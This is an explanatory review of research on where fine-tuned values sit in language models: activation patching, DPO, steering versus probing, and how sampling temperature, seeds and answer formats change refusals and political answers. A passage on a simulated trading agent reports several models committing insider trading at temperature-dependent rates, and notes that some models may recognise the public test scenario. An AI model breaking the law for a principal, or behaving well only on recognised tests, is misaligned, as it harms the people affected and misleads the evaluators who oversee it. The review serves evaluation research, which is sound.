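The two models are Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They share an architecture and a tokenizer, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other. Chaudhury took 80 pairs of replies from a collection in which people had marked the reply they preferred, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. The outcome is the margin between the two replies:

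$$m = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In this test, the model only scores these two existing replies and generates no text.

Activation patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the tuned model on the prompt and each reply, and save its activations.
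2. Run the base model on the same text and record its margin.
3. Run the base model again, but replace its activations at layer 8 with the saved ones. Layers 9 to 15 compute as usual, with the base model's weights, from the replaced activations.
4. Record the new margin and subtract the old one.
5. Repeat for every other layer.

Suppose the nurse's question has a preferred reply, which suggests talking to the colleague first, and a rejected reply, which tells her to ignore the matter. These are invented log-probabilities:

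| Run | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −42.0 | −40.0 | −2.0 |
| Tuned model | −35.0 | −41.0 | +6.0 |
| Base model with the tuned layer 8 | −39.0 | −40.5 | +1.5 |

The base model favours the rejected reply by about 7 to 1, but with the patch it favours the preferred reply by about 4.5 to 1. The patch raises the margin by 3.5 points, or 44% of the 8-point gap between the models.

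### What Chaudhury found

Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model raised the margin, mostly in the middle layers. Mixing the two models' activations had a larger effect as the tuned model's share increased.

Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so pairs with a larger distance at that layer tended to have a smaller gain. This is not what one would expect if the change at layer 8 produced the preference. The zeros are also weak evidence that the other layers are unrelated to the gain, because distances at neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together, and LASSO tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the rest.

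Another test rebuilt the tuned activations at layer 9 from only four directions. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations, and Chaudhury infers that the preference occupies very few dimensions. However, Chaudhury gives the variance in those four directions as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. Also, if the average effects are changes in the margin, the patch multiplied the odds between two replies by a number with about 70 digits, which is far too much for a mild preference.

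Reply length could be part of the explanation. If the rejected replies were 100 tokens longer on average, a patch that lowered every token's log-probability by 1.6 would raise the margin by 160 without any preference. Replacing activations with random noise had almost no effect, which is some evidence against this explanation, because noise should also make tokens less likely. But how much less likely depends on the size of the noise, which Chaudhury does not give. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length would be a better check.

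Patching in the tuned model's activations from the preferred reply raised the margin, while patching in those from the rejected reply lowered it. Chaudhury takes this as a sign of a "directed reward signal". A more mundane explanation is that activations computed from a reply contain information about its words, so copying them makes those words more likely. Patching in the base model's activations from the preferred reply would test this.

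### Present at a layer or stored there

A patch shows that the tuned model's activations at a layer are sufficient to change the outcome, given the layers above, but not that the layer itself produces the difference. Suppose preference training had changed only the weights of layer 3. That layer's altered output would stay in the residual stream, and a patch at layer 8 would copy it along with everything else the tuned model had computed so far. The patch could have a large effect even though layer 8 had identical weights in both models. To find out whether layer 8 itself produces the difference, a researcher could copy only what layer 8 adds to the stream, or exchange that layer's weights.

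Chaudhury's reverse test is harder to reconcile with the localised account. Patching base activations into the tuned model changed the margin very little, which Chaudhury interprets as information flowing one way, from the tuned middle layers to the output. But if the tuned model keeps its preference when layer 8 holds the base model's activations, then layers 9 to 15 must be able to produce the preference without the tuned activations at layer 8. Those activations would then be sufficient to produce the preference in the base model but not necessary in the tuned one.

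The weak effect in late layers is also puzzling. Taken literally, the description says that the method replaces a layer's activations at every token. After a patch at the last layer, the base model applies only its final normalisation and unembedding, so it should nearly reproduce the tuned model's margin. In the invented example, that would be an effect of almost 8 points. A middle layer could have a larger effect only if patching it made the base model favour the preferred reply more strongly than the tuned model does. Perhaps the patches replaced only part of the residual stream.

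A simpler problem with attributing any of this to preference training is that the Instruct model differs from the base model by all of its later training, including training to hold conversations. The paper describes that training as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, but labels a plot "DPO", a kind of preference training. Comparing the models immediately before and after the preference step would separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

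### Where Olmo-3's values changed

Olmo-3's public checkpoints allow this comparison, at least for behaviour. Researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model the same test of values after base training and after each of four later steps. The test has 43,960 requests, each setting two of 265 values against each other. Another language model rated how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers used these ratings to rank the values.

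| Training step | Change in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | Smaller |
| Supervised fine-tuning on instructions | Large, towards safety |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Large, away from safety |
| Reinforcement learning | Smallest |

The reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that software could check, which may be why it hardly affected values.

DPO works directly on Chaudhury's margin. For each pair it minimises

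$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin of the model in training, $m_{\text{ref}}$ the margin of a fixed copy from before this step, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $m$ rises. Nothing in it requires the preferred reply to become more likely. The margin in the nurse example could also go from −2 to +6 if the preferred reply fell from −42 to −45 and the rejected one from −40 to −51. The model would then be more inclined to write something else entirely.

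In a further experiment, the researchers applied DPO to the instruction-tuned Olmo-3, using harmlessness pairs from the collection Chaudhury used. The model became less safe even though the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, probably because even the preferred replies were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. We may therefore learn little about the model's own answers from a patch that raises the margin.

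The researchers also reversed the labels in a smaller DPO run, so the model saw the same replies but learned to favour the other one in each pair. Values associated with refusing then rose, and the changes were larger than with the original labels. Because the replies stayed the same, this is good evidence that the preference labels are an entry point for value-relevant influence. It is less clear how many distinct values changed. For many values in the test, the answer that favours them most is a refusal, so a general change in willingness to refuse would move dozens of them together. They still moved together, though less, in a version of the test designed to avoid refusals.

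### Traces on unrelated text

Training can also change a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its counterpart without that training on 10,000 random texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts.

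Amplifying this difference and adding it back to the trained model made the model write text resembling its training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its steered reply included the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers then gave the activation evidence to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation evidence managed 39%, even with 50 chances. For three of the six models trained on harmful advice, the activation evidence alone was enough to reveal bad training data or odd behaviour.

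To find out what the difference does, Minder and colleagues used a more selective patch:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}$$

$P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the average difference, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The patched activation $\tilde{h}$ takes its component along that direction from the base model and everything else from the tuned one. This patch made the tuned models worse at predicting their training data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting unrelated text. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, in which the tuned model predicts its training subject too readily in any context.

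Their control is more careful than Chaudhury's noise. A random direction may have no effect simply because the model never uses it, so they compared the patch with differences between the model's own activations.

Ordinary preference training is unlikely to leave such clear traces. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts reduced the traces considerably. A hospital that trained its assistant only on stories about reporting colleagues might well find "reporting" in the activations for a cake recipe. That would show what the training was about, but not whether the assistant had come to favour reporting.

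### Reading and steering favour different layers

If a value had a single location in the network, the layer where a probe detects it best should presumably also be a good place to change it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions such as joy and anger, then added emotion vectors at each layer and measured the emotion in the text the models produced.

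| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Layer 27 is the last layer of the Qwen model. Information about emotion is easy to read there, but no later layers remain to process a change. Steering at layer 27 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same increase a random vector produced.

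Wang and colleagues report that steering elsewhere was about 26 times as effective, but that figure compares steering four layers at once with steering one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as at layer 27, though the uncertainty was large because they used only 30 prompts. They also describe the best steering region as the same in all three models, which is a bold claim from so few models, especially since steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers had no clear effect.

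The disagreement does not depend on comparing different layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions at the same layer for truthfulness and sentiment. They used a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means between two groups of texts and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ favours coordinates where the groups overlap little, which helps detection. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

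Suppose the group means differ by (3, 1), and the variance within each group is 9 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is proportional to (3/9, 1/1), or (1, 3). The best detector gives three times as much weight to the second coordinate, even though the groups differ more on the first, because the first is noisier.

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probe for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison fairer than most by adjusting each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, though directions between the two often did better than either. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations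 of model, concept and depth, with ten depths tested per model. Han and colleagues' weaker results from steering with probe weights fit this pattern.

Their figures also cast doubt on whether any one layer is best for probing. They had chosen in advance a layer slightly before the middle of each model, and its average detection score was within 0.004 of the best layer's. When so many layers score almost equally well, the top one may rank first by chance.

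### How later layers undo or repeat an effect

A change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final state in two ways:

$$\Delta h_L = \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta u_k$$

$u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream, and $\Delta u_k$ is the change in that addition caused by $\delta$. Suppose a patch at layer 8 directly raises the lead of "Report" over "Talk" by 3 points. If the later layers lower it by 2.8 in response, the measured effect is 0.2. A researcher would probably dismiss layer 8, although the patch had a large direct effect.

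Something like this may have happened in *Stories in Space*, in which Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the emotions in short stories. Steering with probe weights at one layer changed the emotion readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. Steering at several consecutive layers did change the ratings. Bigelow and colleagues think the later layers had corrected the single-layer change. However, steering at one layer did work with a difference-of-means direction, so the choice of direction also mattered. The probe may have found a direction that later layers don't use much.

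Later layers can also rebuild the original answer from other tokens. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Qwen model ten examples of changing present-tense verbs to past tense, and a Llama model ten translations from English to Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, which made the task hard to recognise. They then copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one.

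| Change to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation after one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Copy it after that block and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Add a steering vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Add the same vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

(A block is a layer, and the numbers are gains in the correct answer's margin as a share of the gain from copying at all later blocks.)

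Copying after only one block (7 in Qwen, 8 in Llama) did almost nothing. The shuffled examples still had their own activations, so attention in later blocks could bring the wrong information back to the last token. Copying at all later blocks produced the correct answer for all 64 prompts in each model. But the last of those copies replaces the vector from which the model predicts the next token, so the output has to match the correct prompt's output whatever happened in earlier blocks. Copying after one block at a time, moving to later blocks, would be more informative because it would show where a single copy becomes sufficient.

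The steering vectors worked, but they were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so steering can succeed without recreating the state the model normally reaches. Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early removed the task-specific effect, so the layers in between did not quickly turn the vector into a lasting representation of their own. These experiments used simple language tasks, and the results may not hold for moral preferences.

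Layers can also duplicate each other's effects, as two lines of Grok's prompt might have done. If layers 8 and 12 of a tuned model each add enough to produce the preference on its own, copying either addition into the base model changes the answer, but removing one from the tuned model does not. This could explain Chaudhury's one-way result.

### "The layer where the value is"

The phrase could mean several things, each with its own test:

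| Claim about layer 8 | Test |
|---|---|
| Training changed how it computes | Exchange that layer's weights between the models |
| Its activations reveal the value | Train a probe there, with a control task |
| Its activations are enough to change the answer | Copy them from the tuned model into the base model |
| The tuned model needs them | Copy them from the base model into the tuned model |
| It is a good place to intervene | Steer there and at other layers, with equal side effects |

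A different layer could come first in each test. The result also depends on which tokens the researcher changes. Copying activations only at the last token leaves the rest of the original prompt available to later layers, while copying them at every token replaces that information too. For the invented nurse example, an accurate report would be that copying the tuned model's layer 8 activations at every token closed 44% of the gap in the margin between two fixed replies. That result doesn't establish whether the patched model would advise the nurse to talk to her colleague, which the researcher can test only by letting the model write a reply.

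## Refusals and moral choices under different temperatures and random seeds

When the hospital's assistant writes its own reply to the nurse, chance also affects the result. The random seed, a number that starts the software's random-number generator, determines which tokens are drawn. Changing the seed gives a new draw from the same probabilities, while changing the temperature alters the probabilities.

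Higher temperatures usually make a model less consistent across repeats of the same request. Their effect on the average answer is much harder to predict. In one test, changing the temperature changed one model's rate of insider trading by 48 percentage points, while three other models stayed near zero at every temperature tested.

### Two options and a lead of two points

Suppose the logit for "Report" is two points higher than the logit for "Talk", and no other token has any real chance. The softmax formula then reduces to

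$$P(\text{Report}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2/T)}$$

| Setting | "Report" | "Talk" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Temperature 2 | 73% | 27% |

Greedy decoding always picks the option with the higher logit, so even a modest lead looks like certainty. Changing the temperature can't reverse that lead, because dividing both logits by the same positive number preserves their order. "Talk", which has the lower logit, therefore stays below 50% at any temperature.

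At a temperature of 0.5, "Talk" is a 2% behaviour, and a tester who draws one reply will miss it 98 times in 100. With 50 independent replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

so more than a third of testers who drew 50 replies would still conclude that the assistant never gives this advice. For a choice that takes a single token, a researcher with access to the probabilities can read them before any sampling, but a full reply has too many possible wordings for that.

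Top-p sampling can remove the minority option completely. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, "Report" reaches the threshold alone, so the software drops "Talk" and the result is the same as under greedy decoding. If the software applies the temperature before the cut, "Talk" stays at zero until the temperature reaches about 1.44, then jumps to 20%. With a threshold of 0.95, "Talk" reappears at a temperature of about 0.68. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists default thresholds of 0.8 for Qwen2.5 and 0.95 for Gemma 4, so two models can give different results at the same temperature simply because their thresholds differ.

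### The same request under twenty settings

In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, revised in October 2026), Larsen measured how often refusals change across temperatures and random seeds. Four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests at 20 settings (four temperatures with five seeds each), giving 70,080 responses in total. The tests used no system prompt and no top-p cutoff. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

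Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its responses that have the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is 20. A request with 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones scores 0.5, and a request that the model always refuses scores 1.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 settings. For most of these requests, the label changed only occasionally. Between 7% and 12% of requests had an index below 0.8, which is Larsen's threshold for an unstable request.

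The share of requests that change also depends on how many responses one collects for each request. An unusual response with a 2% chance on each draw will appear at least once in five draws about 10% of the time, and in twenty draws about 33% of the time. The range of 18% to 28% is therefore not the chance that a user who asks again gets a different answer.

Comparing the five seeds at the same temperature separates the effect of random sampling from the effect of temperature. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds.

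| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single response had the same label as the majority of the five, this time using a larger Llama model as the judge. The labels matched in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five. If a model refused a request 60% of the time, a response picked from a set of five would match that set's majority about 70% of the time, but a new response would match what the model usually does only 60% of the time.

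The models did not become steadily more willing to help as temperature rose. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, about half the average that Larsen's other figures imply for all temperatures together. Larsen suggests that the text at high temperatures may be too incoherent to count as help. Scoring coherence separately would test this. With Llama 3.1's default top-p setting, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 70.5% of replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and nearly all of them at temperature 2. Gibberish is neither a refusal nor compliance, so a judge that must label it as one or the other will distort the count.

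Larsen also reports that, in every model, requests that received more compliant responses had lower stability, and concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when a model refuses nearly everything, any compliant response differs from the majority and lowers the stability index.

### Different labels under greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding the seed should make no difference, yet 5% to 12% of requests still changed label.

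The serving software, which runs the model and handles requests, accounts for some of this variation. When Larsen processed requests in batches of 32, Qwen 2.5 wrote identical text in all five greedy runs for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The likely cause is small numerical differences, which can decide between two nearly tied tokens. Howard and colleagues note that greedy output can also vary with what the server has stored from earlier processing. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, may matter too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that Kumar and colleagues found 2-bit models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Watermarking, which nudges the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text, could in principle also change a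 close choice. A researcher could measure any of these effects by keeping the prompt and sampling settings fixed and changing only that feature.

The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which added noise to the labels. When all five responses to a request are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0. If it were equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81, but this is a rough guess because requests with identical responses may not be typical.

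Different judges also label some responses differently. Claude and the larger Llama model gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. When Larsen kept only those responses, the share of requests that changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions that this filter can also remove genuinely borderline responses, so the drop doesn't measure the judges' error.

Many of the changes are small. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. So in more than half of the requests that changed, the model sometimes refused and sometimes gave partial help, but never fully complied.

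Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen classed 89% of them as unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen thinks the models are unsure whether reproducing such text is harmful. It may also be that a model recalls only part of a song, so its answer looks like partial help. The categories are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but 112 of the 876 requests concerned copyright, so I would not assume that the overall rates apply to requests for dangerous instructions.

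### Insider trading by a simulated agent

Temperature had a much larger effect on some models in a test by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They used a published scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent and can break the law by trading on inside information. Seven models went through it 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. The results for six of them were:

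| Model | Rate of insider trading |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Near zero at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as temperature rises |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, then lower |

A tester who used only temperature 0 would have rated DeepSeek V3.1 as fairly safe. The effect of temperature is too large to be noise. When Libert and colleagues repeated a set of 300 runs six times at the same temperature, the results varied by 3 to 10 points. Changing the temperature moved DeepSeek's rate by 48 points.

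The noise was no smaller at temperature 0. Exact greedy decoding gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so 300 runs should produce a rate of either 0% or 100%. Numerical differences on the servers probably explain the actual rates of 5.3% and 1.7%.

The three models near zero may reliably avoid insider trading. Libert and colleagues point out that they may also have learned to recognise this particular scenario, because it was already public. The three models stayed at zero in 27,000 further runs with changed names, tools and wording, but all the variants kept the scenario's basic structure. For models that did sometimes trade, wording could matter more than temperature. At a fixed temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3's trading rate ranged from 0% to 88.7% across versions that posed the same decision.

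### When temperature changes the average

The two-option example helps explain why the results differ so much. The table gives the average refusal rate in a test with just two requests, for different leads of "refuse" over "comply". A negative lead means that compliance is more likely.

| Leads on the two requests | Greedy | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 100% | 88% | 73% |
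| 2 and −2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 and 10 | 100% | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

If the model leans moderately the same way on both requests, a higher temperature moves the average towards 50%. If it leans in opposite directions, the shifts cancel out and the average stays at 50%, but the reply to each request becomes less predictable. This change can be detected only by sampling the same request repeatedly. With leads of ten points, neither the average nor the spread changes much at ordinary temperatures.

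A single choice between two options cannot explain DeepSeek V3.1, however, because its rate rose from 5.3% to more than half. A reply consists of many tokens, and several openings can lead to the same decision. Suppose an agent's reply starts with "Hold" with probability 0.4, and with "Buy" or "Purchase" with probability 0.3 each. Greedy decoding always picks "Hold", so the agent never trades. At temperature 1 it trades 60% of the time, and at 0.5 it still trades 53% of the time:

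$$\frac{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}{0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.53$$

Halving the temperature squares each token's probability, and the software then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, which may not belong to the most probable decision. This could explain DeepSeek's rise, but not its fall at temperatures above 0.6. Perhaps more replies lacked a valid trade at higher temperatures.

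Further training may be one reason why some models hardly respond to temperature. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to pick a random digit from 0 to 9 and measured the probabilities of the first output token. The base version of OLMo-3 gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would only lower that to about 40%. They also varied temperature, top-p and top-k in sampling tests with Qwen3 models, but could not remove such biases. A high temperature therefore does not remove a bias introduced by training.

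### Studies that find little effect on moral answers

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) conclude that a model's moral consistency does not depend on temperature. They collected five answers to each of 500 moral questions, either by repeating the question or by asking five paraphrases of it. They then extracted a short moral rule from each answer, such as one about when to keep a promise, and measured how similar the rules were in meaning.

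As temperature rose, consistency fell when the same question was repeated but hardly changed when it was paraphrased. The results therefore don't show that temperature has no effect. More plausibly, rewording already varied the answers so much that random sampling added little. Greedy decoding would give the same answer to a nurse who asks the same question twice, but it wouldn't ensure consistent answers to two nurses who phrase the question differently. The models tested, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4, are several years old.

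Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) had 14 models play a teacher at five temperatures from 0 to 1. The models' personality scores stayed broadly the same, as did the stage of moral reasoning that human experts assigned to their answers. The scoring may have hidden some changes in personality, because it kept only the most common of ten answers to each questionnaire item. In the two-option example, the leading option would be the most common of ten answers about nine times in ten even at temperature 2, so the score would usually stay the same even though more than a quarter of the answers had changed.

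That objection doesn't apply to the moral-stage results, where temperature does seem to have had little effect. But when the prompt gave the teacher a flaw such as laziness or offensiveness, the rate of harmful responses fell with temperature in some models, stayed high in others and varied erratically in a few.

Fraser and colleagues found a similar difference between model families. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The models based on Llama complied more often on average at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral.

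Their study also varied the random seed used in training, which changes the model's weights and not just the tokens sampled from it. In the most extreme case, five Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. The ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature. Papers that report a result "across five seeds" should therefore specify whether the seeds were used in training or decoding.

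### Why the first words of a refusal matter

A word sampled early in a reply affects everything after it. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the logit for "Sorry" as the first word is three higher than the logit for "Sure", and that the assistant goes on to refuse 99% of the time after "Sorry" and 5% of the time after "Sure". At temperature 1, it refuses about 95% of the time overall. At temperature 2, it refuses 82% of the time, even if the higher temperature applies only to the first word.

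Howard and colleagues use the opening to protect refusals at high temperatures, which developers may want for more varied text. Their refusal-gated decoding works in three steps:

1. The model writes up to three tokens greedily, and after each one the software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal.
2. If it could not, the software discards those tokens and samples a reply from the original prompt at the high temperature.
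3. If it still could, the model continues greedily. The software returns that reply if it still matches a known refusal at the end, and otherwise samples a new one.

The tests covered seven models and 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the new method preserved 98.3%. The new method still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models didn't refuse under greedy decoding, and the typical delay for these prompts was 2% to 4%.

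The method works because refusals start similarly. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". But since the method returns the whole greedy refusal, its success shows only that the opening predicts a refusal, not that it causes one. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples on prompts it refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal. Ordinary sampling still preserved 93% of the model's refusals on that set, so most replies that lost the stock opening evidently refused in other words.

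A direct test would be to choose the first few tokens greedily, sample the rest at temperature 2, and compare the refusal rate with that of ordinary sampling. If this restored nearly all the lost refusals, sampling in the first few tokens would account for most of temperature's effect on refusals.

The method also takes the greedy reply as its standard, so it preserves refusals even of harmless requests and adds no protection where the greedy reply complies. However, when the greedy reply was a harmless answer, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

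Howard and colleagues found that at temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B kept between 98.5% and 99.7% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding, depending on the set of prompts. Larsen found that 23.6% of requests changed label in the same model at that temperature. Part of the gap arises because sampling a request several times gives it more chances to change label. If each sample has a 1% chance of departing from a refusal, about 5% of requests will show a departure in five samples. Howard and colleagues also removed unlikely tokens before sampling, counted only requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, and had no separate label for partial help. Larsen's figure includes copyright requests and shifts between refusing and hedging. Running both sets of requests with the same token cut-off and the same judge would show how much each difference matters.

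Howard and colleagues also trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything. In all seven models, the probe ranked prompts that the model would refuse under greedy decoding above the others more than 99% of the time. Apart from numerical differences, that activation is the same for every seed. A probe there can reveal how strongly a model leans towards refusing, but it can't predict which of two users with the same request will get an answer, because that difference comes from the random sampling of tokens.

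## The Political Compass Test with forced and open answers

The answer format a researcher asks for can change a model's answer, even under greedy decoding. This is a particular problem for measuring political values, because researchers often use multiple-choice questionnaires written for people, while users seldom ask chatbots questions in that format.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that many researchers have used to place language models on the political spectrum. Models often gave different answers when they were free not to choose an option, when the wording of the question changed, and when they answered in their own words. Later studies found similar effects in newer models. This is strong evidence that a questionnaire score describes a model only in the format used to test it, but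 much weaker evidence that models have no stable leanings.

### One statement in four formats

The test has 62 statements about the economy, society, religion and sex, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." Respondents choose one of "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places each respondent on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

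Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and only three tested robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompts.

The researchers then tested ten models at a temperature of zero. The table shows how they presented one statement, "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral", in each format, with results for the newer of the two GPT-3.5 versions.

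| Format | What surrounds the statement | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | A question about the model's opinion, then the four options | Picked an option for 1 of the 62 statements |
| Forced choice | The same, plus a demand to pick one or the user will lose their job | Picked an option for 61 of the 62 |
| Forced choice, reworded | The opening question asks for the model's "thoughts" or its "view" | Agreed with this statement for "thoughts", disagreed for "view" |
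| Open answer | A situation such as writing a blog post, plus a request for a clear stance | Mostly disagreed with 19 of the 62 statements that it had mostly agreed with under forced choice |

Without the instruction to choose, four of the ten models never picked an option. Even the most compliant, a Mistral model, picked one for only 75.8% of the statements. Two of the researchers read 100 of the answers that the test could not score. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides, but it refused to answer in only 6. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only when forced is a poor guide to its values.

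The paper next compares four ways of forcing a choice, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user's grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models rarely picked an option under any of them. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped picking options when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dead grandmother, while one Mistral model picked an option every time. These results show whether a model takes a side, but not whether it takes the same side under each instruction.

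The third experiment kept the statements and options fixed and varied only the opening question, using ten wordings. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective" moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 (further left) and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5 (less libertarian). GPT-3.5 moved about as far between its two most distant wordings. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23, though both models always landed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart.

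For the open answers, the researchers wrote ten situations, such as a debate, a podcast or a newspaper commentary. GPT-4 classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones at least 99% of the time. Mistral switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 23 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 19. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement.

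### A change of politics or a habit of agreeing

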